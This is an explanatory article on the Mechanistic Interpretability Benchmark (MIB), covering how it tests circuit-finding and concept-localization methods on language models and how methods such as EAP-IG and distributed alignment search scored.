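# MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: how well interpretability methods performed

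## What MIB is and how it tests interpretability methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is a public set of tests for methods used to study the inside of language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. For example, they try to find which parts of the network it uses to complete a sentence or add two numbers, and what those parts represent. Twenty-three researchers built MIB, with Aaron Mueller and Atticus Geiger as joint first authors, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025.

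Before MIB, the field had many methods but no agreed way to rank them. According to *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), researchers usually compared a new method with older ones in an ad hoc test, typically on one or two tasks and one or two models. A method could win such a test without being better in general. Earlier benchmarks were narrower. SAEBench, for instance, scores only one family of methods, sparse autoencoders. MIB holds the tasks, models, data and metrics fixed, so that differences in score come from the methods.

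Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods for locating the parts of a model that carry out a task were those that use gradients to estimate how much each part matters and those that learn which parts to keep. For locating where a model represents a given concept, a supervised method called distributed alignment search (DAS) generally performed best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to break a model's internal activity into separate features, did no better than the raw numbers the model computes. The researchers take the clear gaps between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. In the lay summary of *MIB*, they add that newer methods were generally more effective and that the benchmark also reproduced known findings, which served as a sanity check.

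### Hidden vectors, counterfactual inputs and activation patching

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called the hidden vector. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest language model MIB uses, the hidden vector has 768 entries. MIB calls any entry of any hidden vector a neuron, although many researchers use the word only for units that come immediately after a non-linear function. In MIB's comparison of sparse autoencoders with "neurons", the neurons are therefore the individual entries of the hidden vector.

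Most of the components that produce these vectors are attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, or multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately. A connection, or edge, runs from one component to a later one that takes its output as input. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that is meant to account for the model's behaviour on a task.

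Every test in MIB uses pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt is "After Nick and John spent some time at the car dealership ...", and the right continuation is "John". The other prompt changes only the second "Nick" to "Bob". Bob could be offering the nail to either man, so there is no longer a right answer. This altered prompt, called a counterfactual input, supplies replacement values for the model's internal activity.

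In activation patching, a researcher first runs the model on the "Bob" prompt and stores each component's output. She then runs it on the original prompt, but replaces one component's output with the stored value and lets the later layers continue from there. If the model's score for "John" drops relative to its score for "Nick", that component was carrying information about the second name that the model was using. If the scores don't change, the component may still be useful. For example, a component that helps the model recognise that a name should come next would do much the same on both prompts, so swapping its output would change little.

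The choice of counterfactual largely determines what a test measures, so Mueller and colleagues fix one set of input pairings for everyone. They prefer counterfactual values to the common alternatives of setting a component to zero or adding noise, because a counterfactual value is one the model would produce on some input. For comparison, they also include methods that substitute average or optimised values.

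Each name prompt comes with eight counterfactuals, including the "Bob" version. Another replaces the second "Nick" with "John", which makes "Nick" the right answer. According to the ICML text, the circuit tests use this "John" version, but a preprint says they use the "Bob" version. This affects how to read the scores, because values from the "Bob" prompt only remove the clue about who is giving the nail, while values from the "John" prompt push the model towards the wrong name.

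### Two tracks

MIB has two tracks, each with its own leaderboard.

The circuit localization track tests whether a method can find the components that matter for a task, without requiring it to explain what they do. Entrants submit a circuit, or a ranking of components or connections from which the organisers can build one. The evaluation then replaces all values outside the circuit with values from a counterfactual prompt. With the dealership prompt, a good circuit still favours "John" over "Nick" after this replacement. The organisers repeat the test at several circuit sizes and summarise the results in two scores. CPR measures how well the circuits do the task, and CMD measures how closely they match the whole model's behaviour.

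The causal variable localization track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a given concept. In the dealership sentence, the concept might be which of the two names appears twice. The entrant supplies a function that re-expresses a hidden vector in new coordinates, called features, and says which features hold the concept. The evaluation then overwrites only those features. If they really hold the concept, the model's output should change or stay the same as a hypothesised algorithm for the task predicts. A counterfactual for this track needs a definite right answer, so Mueller and colleagues use three versions that swap "Nick" and "John" and leave out "Bob".

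The MIB paper concedes that the split between the two problems is somewhat artificial, because better features might make for better circuits. For example, a researcher could first break an MLP's output into features and then look for the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the two problems separate to get cleaner measurements.

### The tasks

Four tasks appear in both tracks. Researchers had already studied two of them heavily, and Mueller and colleagues picked the other two because hardly anyone had studied them. If a field tests its methods on the same few tasks for years, the methods may end up fitted to those tasks.

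The dealership sentence belongs to the most studied task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must name the person who receives something. The sentences come from templates filled in with first names, places and everyday objects. Each name is a single token in every model, so swapping one name for another doesn't shift the position of any other token.

The arithmetic task is to add or subtract two numbers of up to two digits, as in "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", where the answer is 91. Each pair of numbers appears in six phrasings, some in words and some in symbols. Some counterfactuals target one step of the calculation. For instance, changing the numbers to 21 and 60 removes the carried 1. If a researcher could transfer only the absence of a carry to the original sum, the model should answer 81.

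The synthetic multiple-choice task (MCQA) tests whether a model can handle this format. A prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour a box is, and lists gray, black, white and brown as options A to D. The prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to match the colour to its letter. Counterfactual prompts move the correct colour to another position, replace the letters with numbers or other letters, or change the object or its colour.

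The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) uses the same four-option format for real grade-school science questions. One question is how a tiger gets its stripes, and the answer is "from its parents". MIB scores ARC's Easy and Challenge parts separately because the models do much worse on the Challenge part. Mueller and colleagues describe their work as the first mechanistic study of how language models handle ARC.

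A fifth task, RAVEL, appears only in the causal variable track. It uses prompts about cities, such as "Paris is on the continent of", which the model should complete with "Europe". It tests whether a method can separate a city's continent from its country and its language inside the model.

### The models, and why some pairs are missing

MIB uses four existing language models: Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, Google's Gemma-2 2B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B and OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2 Small has 117 million. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the other three from 2024, and all four are far smaller than the models in wide use in 2026. MIB includes GPT-2 Small because so much earlier interpretability work used it.

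Looking for the mechanism behind an ability makes little sense if the model lacks that ability, so Mueller and colleagues measured how often each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentages for the public test sets.

| Model | IOI | MCQA | Addition | Subtraction | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71 | 92 | 96 | 88 | 93 | 79 |
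| Gemma-2 2B | 83 | 100 | 65 | 43 | 79 | 59 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99 | 100 | 37 | 29 | 73 | 58 |
| GPT-2 Small | 92 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark concentrates on pairs of model and task where accuracy is at least 75%. GPT-2 Small reaches that threshold only on IOI, and Qwen-2.5 narrowly misses it on ARC Easy. Even when only its choice among the four listed options was counted, GPT-2 Small scored 30% on MCQA and 23% on both parts of ARC, about what guessing would give, so its failures there are not just a matter of answering in the wrong form.

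The accuracy requirement is not strict, though. Llama-3.1 scored 71% on IOI but is still in the circuit track. This is probably because the 71% counts whatever word the model produces first, whereas the circuit scores compare only two candidate names, and Llama-3.1 got that comparison right every time. Gemma-2 got only 65% of additions right, but the causal variable results still include a search for the variable for the carried one in its addition. The circuit track has eleven model-task pairs, if addition and subtraction count as one task: all four models on IOI, three on MCQA, two on ARC Easy, and only Llama-3.1 on arithmetic and ARC Challenge.

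Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, and Mueller and colleagues point out on the project's website that this makes it hard to say what the best possible score would be. For the circuit track, they therefore added a fifth model, a small transformer (the same type of network as the others) that they trained to perform IOI through a circuit they designed. The idea comes from *InterpBench*, in which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built a collection of such networks by training each one's internal computation to match a known algorithm. With this model, the organisers can check directly whether a method ranks the true connections above the rest.

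### Data and leaderboard

Researchers develop a method on the training data, adjust its settings on the validation data and try it out on a public test set. A private test set, which the organisers keep to themselves, decides the official score. Mueller and colleagues give these sizes:

| Dataset | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
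| MCQA | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

RAVEL is listed with 100,000 training examples, 16,000 validation examples and a single test figure of 1,000. Some of the test sets used to be larger. For example, the file history of mib-bench's *arithmetic_addition*, the public download page for the addition data, shows that the test set was cut to 1,000 randomly chosen examples.

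The multiple-choice set is far smaller. Methods that learn from data have 110 training examples, and the test set has 50 questions, so each question counts for two percentage points of accuracy. For IOI, each split has its own sentence templates, names, places and objects, so a method cannot do well on the private set by memorizing particular names from the training data.

Both leaderboards are on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop, built a competition on MIB, and its call for entries, *Shared Task* (2025), gives the rules. A circuit entry is either a set of importance scores, one for each component or connection, or nine ready-made circuits, the smallest with at most 0.1% of the model's connections and the largest with at most 50%. An entry for the other track contains the trained function that re-expresses the hidden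 vectors, its inverse, the features that hold the concept, and code that selects the token positions at which to apply the function. The organisers run the private test and accept two entries a week, which limits how far anyone can tune a method to the hidden data by trial and error. The competition's results came out in November 2025, when Arad and colleagues said the leaderboard would stay open.

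Entrants do not have to cover every model and task, and many circuit entries leave most model-task pairs blank. The leaderboard recalculates its averages when a visitor filters by model or task. Without filtering, a method tested only on the easy pairs can rank above one tested on all of them.

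## Which methods find circuits best

EAP-IG-inputs, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, was the best method overall on MIB's circuit track. It led clearly on one of the track's two scores and narrowly on the other. It was not the best method on the one network whose true circuit the researchers knew.

### How the scores work

Both scores start from faithfulness, which compares a circuit with the whole model and with an "empty" circuit, in which counterfactual values replace everything. For each of the three, Mueller and colleagues measure the logit difference, *m*. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, and *m* is the logit of the right answer minus that of the counterfactual prompt's answer. Faithfulness is then:

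*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

Suppose the whole model scores "John" 4 points above "Nick", the empty circuit scores "John" 2 points below "Nick", and the circuit being tested scores "John" 2.5 points above. The tested circuit's faithfulness is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.75. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the whole model.

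Faithfulness depends on the circuit's size, so MIB measures it at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's connections. CPR is the area under the curve formed by joining these ten points with straight lines, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, and 0 is best.

CPR and CMD differ most when faithfulness goes above 1. Some components push a model away from the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. CPR rewards this and CMD penalises it, so Mueller and colleagues usually build two sets of circuits from the same importance scores. They keep the connections with the highest scores for CPR, and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

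*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tested its own method, JuntaLearner, and another called MAttr on twelve model-task pairs from MIB. MAttr had a higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored higher than the whole model. MAttr's CMD averaged about 0.92, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

Suppose a bad method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to half of the connections, and 1 only at full size. The faithfulness curve then rises in a straight line over the last half of the range, so the area under it is 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25. This gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings got exactly these scores on GPT-2's indirect object task (IOI), and close to them elsewhere.

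By the same arithmetic, large circuits dominate both scores. Sizes from 20% to 100% of the connections make up 80% of the range. The circuit with half of the connections alone has a weight of 0.4, while the four smallest circuits, with 1% or less, have a combined weight of about 0.014. A researcher who wants to study a circuit by hand needs a small one, but a method could fail completely at those sizes and lose very few points.

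### How the methods rank connections

The most direct method is exact patching, which applies activation patching to each connection in turn and records how much the logit difference changes. This takes a long time on a large model, and Mueller and colleagues left out any method that needed more than a week, so they ran exact patching on only three model-task pairs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects together. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*, the estimate is:

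effect ≈ (*a* − *a′*) × slope

Here *a* and *a′* are the outputs of *u* on the original and counterfactual prompts, and the slope is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of *v*. The number of runs doesn't grow with the number of connections. But the estimate treats the model's response as linear, and it often isn't. For example, the slope can be close to zero at the original prompt even though replacing *a* with *a′* would change the answer.

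EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the slope over several points between the counterfactual and the original. MIB uses five steps. There are two variants:

- **EAP-IG-inputs** blends only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start, and lets the network compute everything after them. Its cost grows with the number of steps.
- **EAP-IG-activations** blends the activations inside the model, one layer at a time. Its cost grows with the number of steps times the number of layers, so for the 12-layer GPT-2 Small it needs about twelve times as many runs.

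The inputs variant is still an approximation because it multiplies the average slope by the component's total change. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this works well only if the component changes at a fairly steady rate between the two prompts.

Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns which connections to keep by giving each one a probability of belonging to the circuit. It repeatedly weakens or removes connections at random according to these probabilities. Training adjusts the probabilities to keep the model's predictions close to the original with as few connections as possible. UGS therefore considers many connections together, unlike EAP. It needs so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could not run it on the larger models with an 80-gigabyte GPU.

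Information flow routes (IFR) gives a connection a high score if the sending component's output closely resembles the receiving component's input, on the assumption that the sender contributed much of that input. It uses neither counterfactuals nor interventions.

### Scores on the language models

The table shows CMD on the public test sets for five of the eleven model-task pairs. MCQA is the synthetic multiple-choice task, and ARC is the set of science questions. EAP and the node methods use counterfactual values here. A dash means Mueller and colleagues did not run the method.

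| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, MCQA | Llama-3.1, ARC Easy | Llama-3.1, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |
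| Nodes, EAP-style | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Nodes, EAP-IG-style | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IFR | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Across all eleven pairs, CMD averages 0.068 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.075 for plain EAP and 0.095 for EAP-IG-activations. EAP would be slightly ahead of EAP-IG-inputs without Qwen's IOI task, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02 and EAP scored 0.15. On Llama's ARC Challenge, EAP did better, with 0.18 against 0.22 for EAP-IG-inputs.

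EAP-IG-inputs has a much larger advantage on CPR, where it averages 1.56, against 1.30 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.93 for EAP. So integrated gradients helped most with finding the components that push towards the right answer. The ARC Challenge results need some caution, though, because the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs was 0.98 on the public test set but 0.31 on the private one, where random circuits scored 0.25.

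Node-level methods rank parts of components instead of connections, and they did badly on CMD. This is largely because of how MIB measures circuit size. Including a node counts as including all of its outgoing connections, so a circuit made of nodes reaches the size limit quickly. A single attention head or MLP can exceed the smallest limit, so Mueller and colleagues instead ranked single entries of the output vectors, each of which counts as a small fraction of the component's connections. Results on CPR were more mixed, and the node method with integrated gradients had the highest scores of all methods on MCQA for Gemma-2 (1.71) and Llama-3.1 (1.87).

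The test also favours methods that use counterfactual values to search for circuits, because the evaluation always fills in counterfactual values too. EAP can estimate the effect of replacing a component's output with a counterfactual value, with its average, or with a fixed value optimised to do as little harm as possible. On the IOI task with GPT-2, EAP scored 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimised values. Mueller and colleagues expected this result because the search and the evaluation used the same kind of replacement. It doesn't show that counterfactual values are better for every purpose.

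### The network with a known circuit

Faithfulness can't show whether a method has found the right connections, because different circuits may behave alike. MIB allows a direct check with a small extra network that has an IOI circuit built in and six layers of four attention heads each. Mueller and colleagues score each method's ranking of the connections by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one should score about 0.5.

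| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimised values | 0.77 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| IFR | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 |

EAP-IG-inputs, the best method overall, only ties with IFR here, even though IFR did little better than random on several of the language models. The counterfactual version of EAP also loses its advantage and scores slightly below the other two versions.

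One likely reason is that the metrics measure different things. AUROC counts every true connection equally, so a method loses points for ranking any of them low, even those with small effects. CMD and CPR depend on the circuit's behaviour, mostly at large sizes, where a few missing connections may not matter. But the AUROC scores come from a single small network, and random ranking scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, so gaps of a few hundredths probably mean little.

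Exact patching did surprisingly badly, given that it measures what the other methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest two explanations. They gave it fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each connection separately, so its results may not predict what happens when many connections change together. For instance, if two connections carry the same information, replacing only one has little effect, but replacing both could make the model's answer wrong.

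Too few examples would make a ranking noisier, which should pull the score towards 0.5, not down to 0.28. The explanation about separate testing fits this result better, but it is also incomplete, because UGS considers many connections at once and still did not come first.

### ACDC

Mueller and colleagues did not run ACDC (automated circuit discovery), the best-known earlier method, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. ACDC works backwards from the model's output. It patches one connection at a time with its counterfactual value and removes the connection if the output changes little. Unlike exact patching, it tests each connection with the earlier removals still in place.

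MIB's scores can't show where ACDC would rank, so the case for preferring gradient methods to it comes from earlier work. In 2024, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy himself compared a gradient method with ACDC in *Attribution patching outperforms automated circuit discovery*.

### Later entries

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition. Arad and colleagues report notable gains, but their results tables are hard to use for judging small differences. They label the scores as private-test results, yet the rows for EAP and EAP-IG match MIB's public-test scores. For example, they give EAP-IG-inputs a CPR of 1.85 for GPT-2 on the IOI task, which is the public-test score in MIB's own tables, where the private-test score is 1.89. The teams' own papers allow fairer comparisons.

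Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. For each connection, their best entry averages the four scores from EAP, the two EAP-IG variants and edge pruning, a learned-mask method that they started from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. Its CPR averaged 1.83 on the private sets for GPT-2 on IOI and Qwen on IOI and MCQA, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs. Most of the gain came from GPT-2, where CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.43.

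The paper's own table shows no improvement in CMD, which averages 0.03 for both the baseline and the combined method. However, the baseline scores in that table match MIB's scores for EAP-IG-activations. Compared with MIB's private scores for EAP-IG-inputs, the combined method ties on the two IOI tasks and improves CMD on MCQA from 0.08 to 0.04.

In a second paper with the main title *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they picked connections. They recalculated the scores on ten resampled versions of the training data and found that 9.1% of connections in GPT-2's IOI task, and 6.5% in Qwen's MCQA task, switched between helping and hurting. They filtered out these connections when optimising for CPR. For CMD, they required a minimum share of the chosen connections to have positive scores. They also replaced the usual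 step-by-step selection with an optimiser that finds the best set of linked connections of a given size.

On the public test sets, these changes improved CMD in four of six cases, by less than 0.003 each time, and worsened it in the other two. CPR also improved in four of six cases, with the largest gain for Qwen on the IOI task, from 2.27 to 2.51. The optimiser achieved much higher total importance scores than step-by-step selection, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the importance scores are inaccurate, which would limit any selection method.

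Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. The method did very well on the IOI task with GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02. With Qwen, the scores on the same task were 0.35 and 0.57, not far from random. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few paths in the deeper model.

In 2026 Arora and colleagues tested relevance patching (RelP), which calculates gradients through a simplified version of the model, with parts of the non-linear operations held fixed at their values on the given prompt. It needs only one backward pass. On Llama-3.1, the only MIB model they tested, RelP's CMD was 0.01 on IOI, 0.00 on arithmetic, 0.11 on MCQA and 0.15 on both parts of ARC. It had the best or joint-best score on three of the five tasks, so they call it the best attribution method on MIB. But its average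 of 0.08 equals plain EAP's, and they reported the best of several RelP variants. Its clearest improvement over EAP was on ARC Challenge, where it scored 0.15 and EAP scored 0.18.

Comparing scores across papers is even riskier, because the same baseline can score very differently in another setup. For EAP-IG-inputs with GPT-2 on the IOI task, MIB reports a CPR of 1.85, while *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports 0.97. That paper's own method, which uses the geometry of the model's answer tokens, scored about as well as EAP and EAP-IG in its tests.

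### Stability and specificity

A high score shows that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on a task, but not that the same method would find the same circuit again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether it would on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. Their three tasks included IOI, but they did not use MIB's data. For each task, they drew 100 resampled datasets, ran EAP-IG on each, and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

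The average index was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The index was about 0.8 with new data of the same kind or paraphrased prompts. For one task on the instruction-tuned Llama, changing two EAP-IG settings, how it combined scores across prompts and which replacement values it used, produced a circuit that barely overlapped with the typical one (an index of 0.09).

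Part of the instability comes from the model. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection varied from prompt to prompt by about half of its average size, and EAP's estimates often varied by more than their average. Many of the circuits in this study were tiny, with sizes from 3 to 33 in the tests on the instruction-tuned Llama. MIB gives circuits that small almost no weight, so a method could be unstable in this way and still get a good CMD. Some instability also exists on MIB's own data, where connections changed sign in Nikankin and colleagues' tests.

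A circuit can also be faithful without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks on five models. They took the multiple-choice colour task from MIB, and Gemma-2 2B is the only model in both studies. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of attention heads and MLPs. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

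Task circuits found with EAP-IG were consistent across prompts, covering a median of 89% of the components selected for a single prompt. But switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead, the circuits were much more specific to their task, but they covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a single prompt.

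MIB tests each circuit only on its own task, so a circuit made largely of general-purpose components could score well. However, Li and Subramani set components to zero, which also removes computation that every task needs, while MIB's counterfactual values preserve much of it. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions using average values instead of zeros.

They also found that the circuits EAP-IG and RelP selected for the same task overlapped less (a Jaccard index of 0.23) than the circuits EAP-IG selected for two different tasks (0.56). Two methods with similar scores on MIB may therefore select largely different parts of the model.

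## Which methods find causal variables best

Distributed alignment search (DAS) generally did best in MIB's causal variable track. Mueller and colleagues measured accuracy for 18 combinations of task, model and concept, and DAS had the highest average across layers in 17 of them. When each method was judged by its best single layer, DAS came first or tied for first in 13. No method convincingly found the carried 1 in addition problems.

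### How the test works

For the test, researchers first guess the steps a language model goes through and write them as a small algorithm, called a causal model, whose variables stand for concepts. For addition, the algorithm adds the ones digits, records in a variable whether there is a 1 to carry, and then adds the tens digits and the carry.

For example, 17 + 25 = 42 has a carry because 7 + 5 is 12, while 30 + 47 has no carry. A researcher runs the algorithm on 17 + 25 but sets the carry to its value in 30 + 47, which changes the output to 32. She then runs the language model on 17 + 25 and overwrites the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the model also outputs 32, it passes on this pair.

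This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the model and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. Mueller and colleagues exclude pairs where the model answers either prompt incorrectly without a swap, so the scores only concern how it reaches correct answers.

In the multiple-choice tasks, the algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the original prompt labels its options A to D, while the counterfactual labels them W to Z and has its correct answer in second place. Swapping in the answer position from the counterfactual should make the model output B, the second letter in the original prompt, while swapping in the answer token should make it output X.

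When a RAVEL prompt asks for the continent of Paris, swapping in the continent from a prompt about Tokyo should change the answer to "Asia". Swapping in the country should leave the answer as "Europe". About half of the swaps should change the answer, so a method that changed nothing would score about 50%.

### How the methods choose features

The simplest baseline swaps the full hidden vector, so it can't separate two concepts that share a vector. When the variable is the answer token, the swap is guaranteed to work at the last layer. The model computes its next token from that layer's vector at the last position, so copying the vector from the counterfactual prompt also copies that prompt's answer, which is what the algorithm predicts for this variable. The baseline's best-layer score is therefore 100% for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 on both multiple-choice tasks, but this isn't evidence of how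 the models work.

DBM selects from ready-made features, which can be neurons, sparse autoencoder features, or principal components (the directions along which the hidden vectors vary most). The MIB paper expands the abbreviation as both "desiderata-based masking" and "differential binary masking". Each feature gets a mask value between 0, which leaves it alone, and 1, which swaps it completely. Training adjusts these values so that the model's output after the swap matches the algorithm's, and gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1.

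DAS makes its own features. It rotates the coordinate system of the hidden vector, so that each new coordinate can combine many neurons, and then swaps the first *k* of the new coordinates. The resulting vector is:

*h*(new) = *h*(original) + *R* *R*ᵀ (*h*(counterfactual) − *h*(original))

The *k* columns of *R* are orthogonal directions. The new vector has the counterfactual's values along these directions and keeps the original's values along all directions orthogonal to them.

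The directions start random. At each training step, DAS performs the swap on a batch of prompt pairs and calculates the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives little probability to the output the algorithm predicts. It then adjusts the directions to reduce the loss, without changing the language model. The researchers set *k* in advance to 16 for the answer position and the carry, an eighth of the hidden vector's size for RAVEL, and half the vector's size for the answer token.

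Suppose the sum of two neurons represents one concept and their difference represents another. DBM would have to swap both neurons, which changes both concepts, but DAS can swap the sum alone. DAS also learns more parameters. Llama-3.1's hidden vectors have 4,096 entries, so DAS learns 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 parameters for the answer position at one layer, while DBM on neurons learns 4,096.

### Scores

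The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions and kept the best one.

| Variable | Model | DAS | DBM on neurons | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, answer position | Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 44 (77) |
| MCQA, answer position | Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 49 (99) |
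| MCQA, answer token | Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 61 (100) |
| ARC Easy, answer position | Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 47 (72) |
| RAVEL, continent | Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 48 (62) |
| RAVEL, country | Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 47 (53) |
| Addition, carry | Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 29 (35) |
| Addition, carry | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 35 (45) |

A method's score at its best layer shows whether it can find the variable in any layer, while its average score also depends on how many layers it can find the variable in. For Qwen's answer position, DAS leads DBM by 18 points on average but by only 1 point at the best layer, where even swapping the full vector works. A method's average may be low simply because the model represents the concept in only a few layers. The leaderboard ranks entries by an average over layers.

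DAS found Gemma's answer position in the middle layers, first at the letter of the right option and then at the last token. This fits the hypothesised algorithm, in which the model finds the position before it looks up the letter.

DAS was best or joint best at the best layer in all but five cases. Four of those involve the answer token, for which the full vector is bound to do well. The fifth is the carry on Gemma, where DAS also had a lower average than DBM. For Llama's answer position on ARC Easy, DAS did only slightly better than principal components, averaging 74% against 72%. But principal components did badly on MCQA, probably because 110 training prompts are too few to calculate good components. For Qwen's answer token, they averaged 22%, against 46% for neurons.

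The indirect object task (IOI) has a different score because its algorithm predicts a number. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified four attention heads in GPT-2 Small that make the model less likely to repeat the giver's name. These heads carry information about which name it is and whether it came first or second. Mueller and colleagues fitted this formula to the effects of swapping the heads' outputs:

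logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name

Each signal is 1 normally and −1 if the swap reverses it. The formula predicts about 2.8 logits without a swap, 1.3 if only the name signal reverses, and −1.2 if only the position signal does. The score is the mean squared error of these predictions, so lower is better. DAS scored 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, while DBM on neurons scored 2.22 and 2.35, so DAS did better on the name but hardly any better on position. An error of 2.08 corresponds to about 1.4 logits, nearly as much as the 1.5-logit change that reversing the name should cause. Even the best method therefore matched the formula only roughly, although some of the error may come from the formula itself.

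Mueller and colleagues do not find DAS's success surprising, because it is the only method that uses the hypothesised algorithm to create its features. DBM uses the algorithm only to select among existing features. They therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for methods that learn features without supervision, though not a strict ceiling, since they did not tune any method exhaustively. They also conclude from DAS's lead over DBM that directions combining several neurons are generally better units of analysis than single neurons.

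### The carried 1

Llama's best score for the carry, 65%, depends on the choice of counterfactuals. Half of the prompt pairs are random, and the other half are designed to change the carry while keeping much else the same. Swapping the carry should not change the answer in about half of the random pairs, so a method that did nothing would pass those and none of the designed pairs, scoring about 25%. DAS's 31% on Gemma is not far above this, and Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as at chance.

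On the designed pairs, DAS seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers, at the last token. But the carry and the tens digit of the answer always change together in these pairs, so DAS may have found the tens digit instead. For example, one pair is 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Swapping the carry from the second sum into the first would change the answer from 92 to 82. Swapping the tens digit would have the same effect, because 11 + 71 is 82.

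Random pairs can distinguish the carry from the tens digit of the answer. For example, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32, but replacing the tens digit should change it to 72. Mueller and colleagues report that DAS failed completely on the random pairs, and they conclude that it had probably found the tens digit. Llama's 65% therefore probably comes mostly from the designed pairs.

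They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly, in which case no rotation could isolate it. Llama's higher score may have to do with tokenization, since Llama treats a number such as 17 as one token while Gemma splits it into digits.

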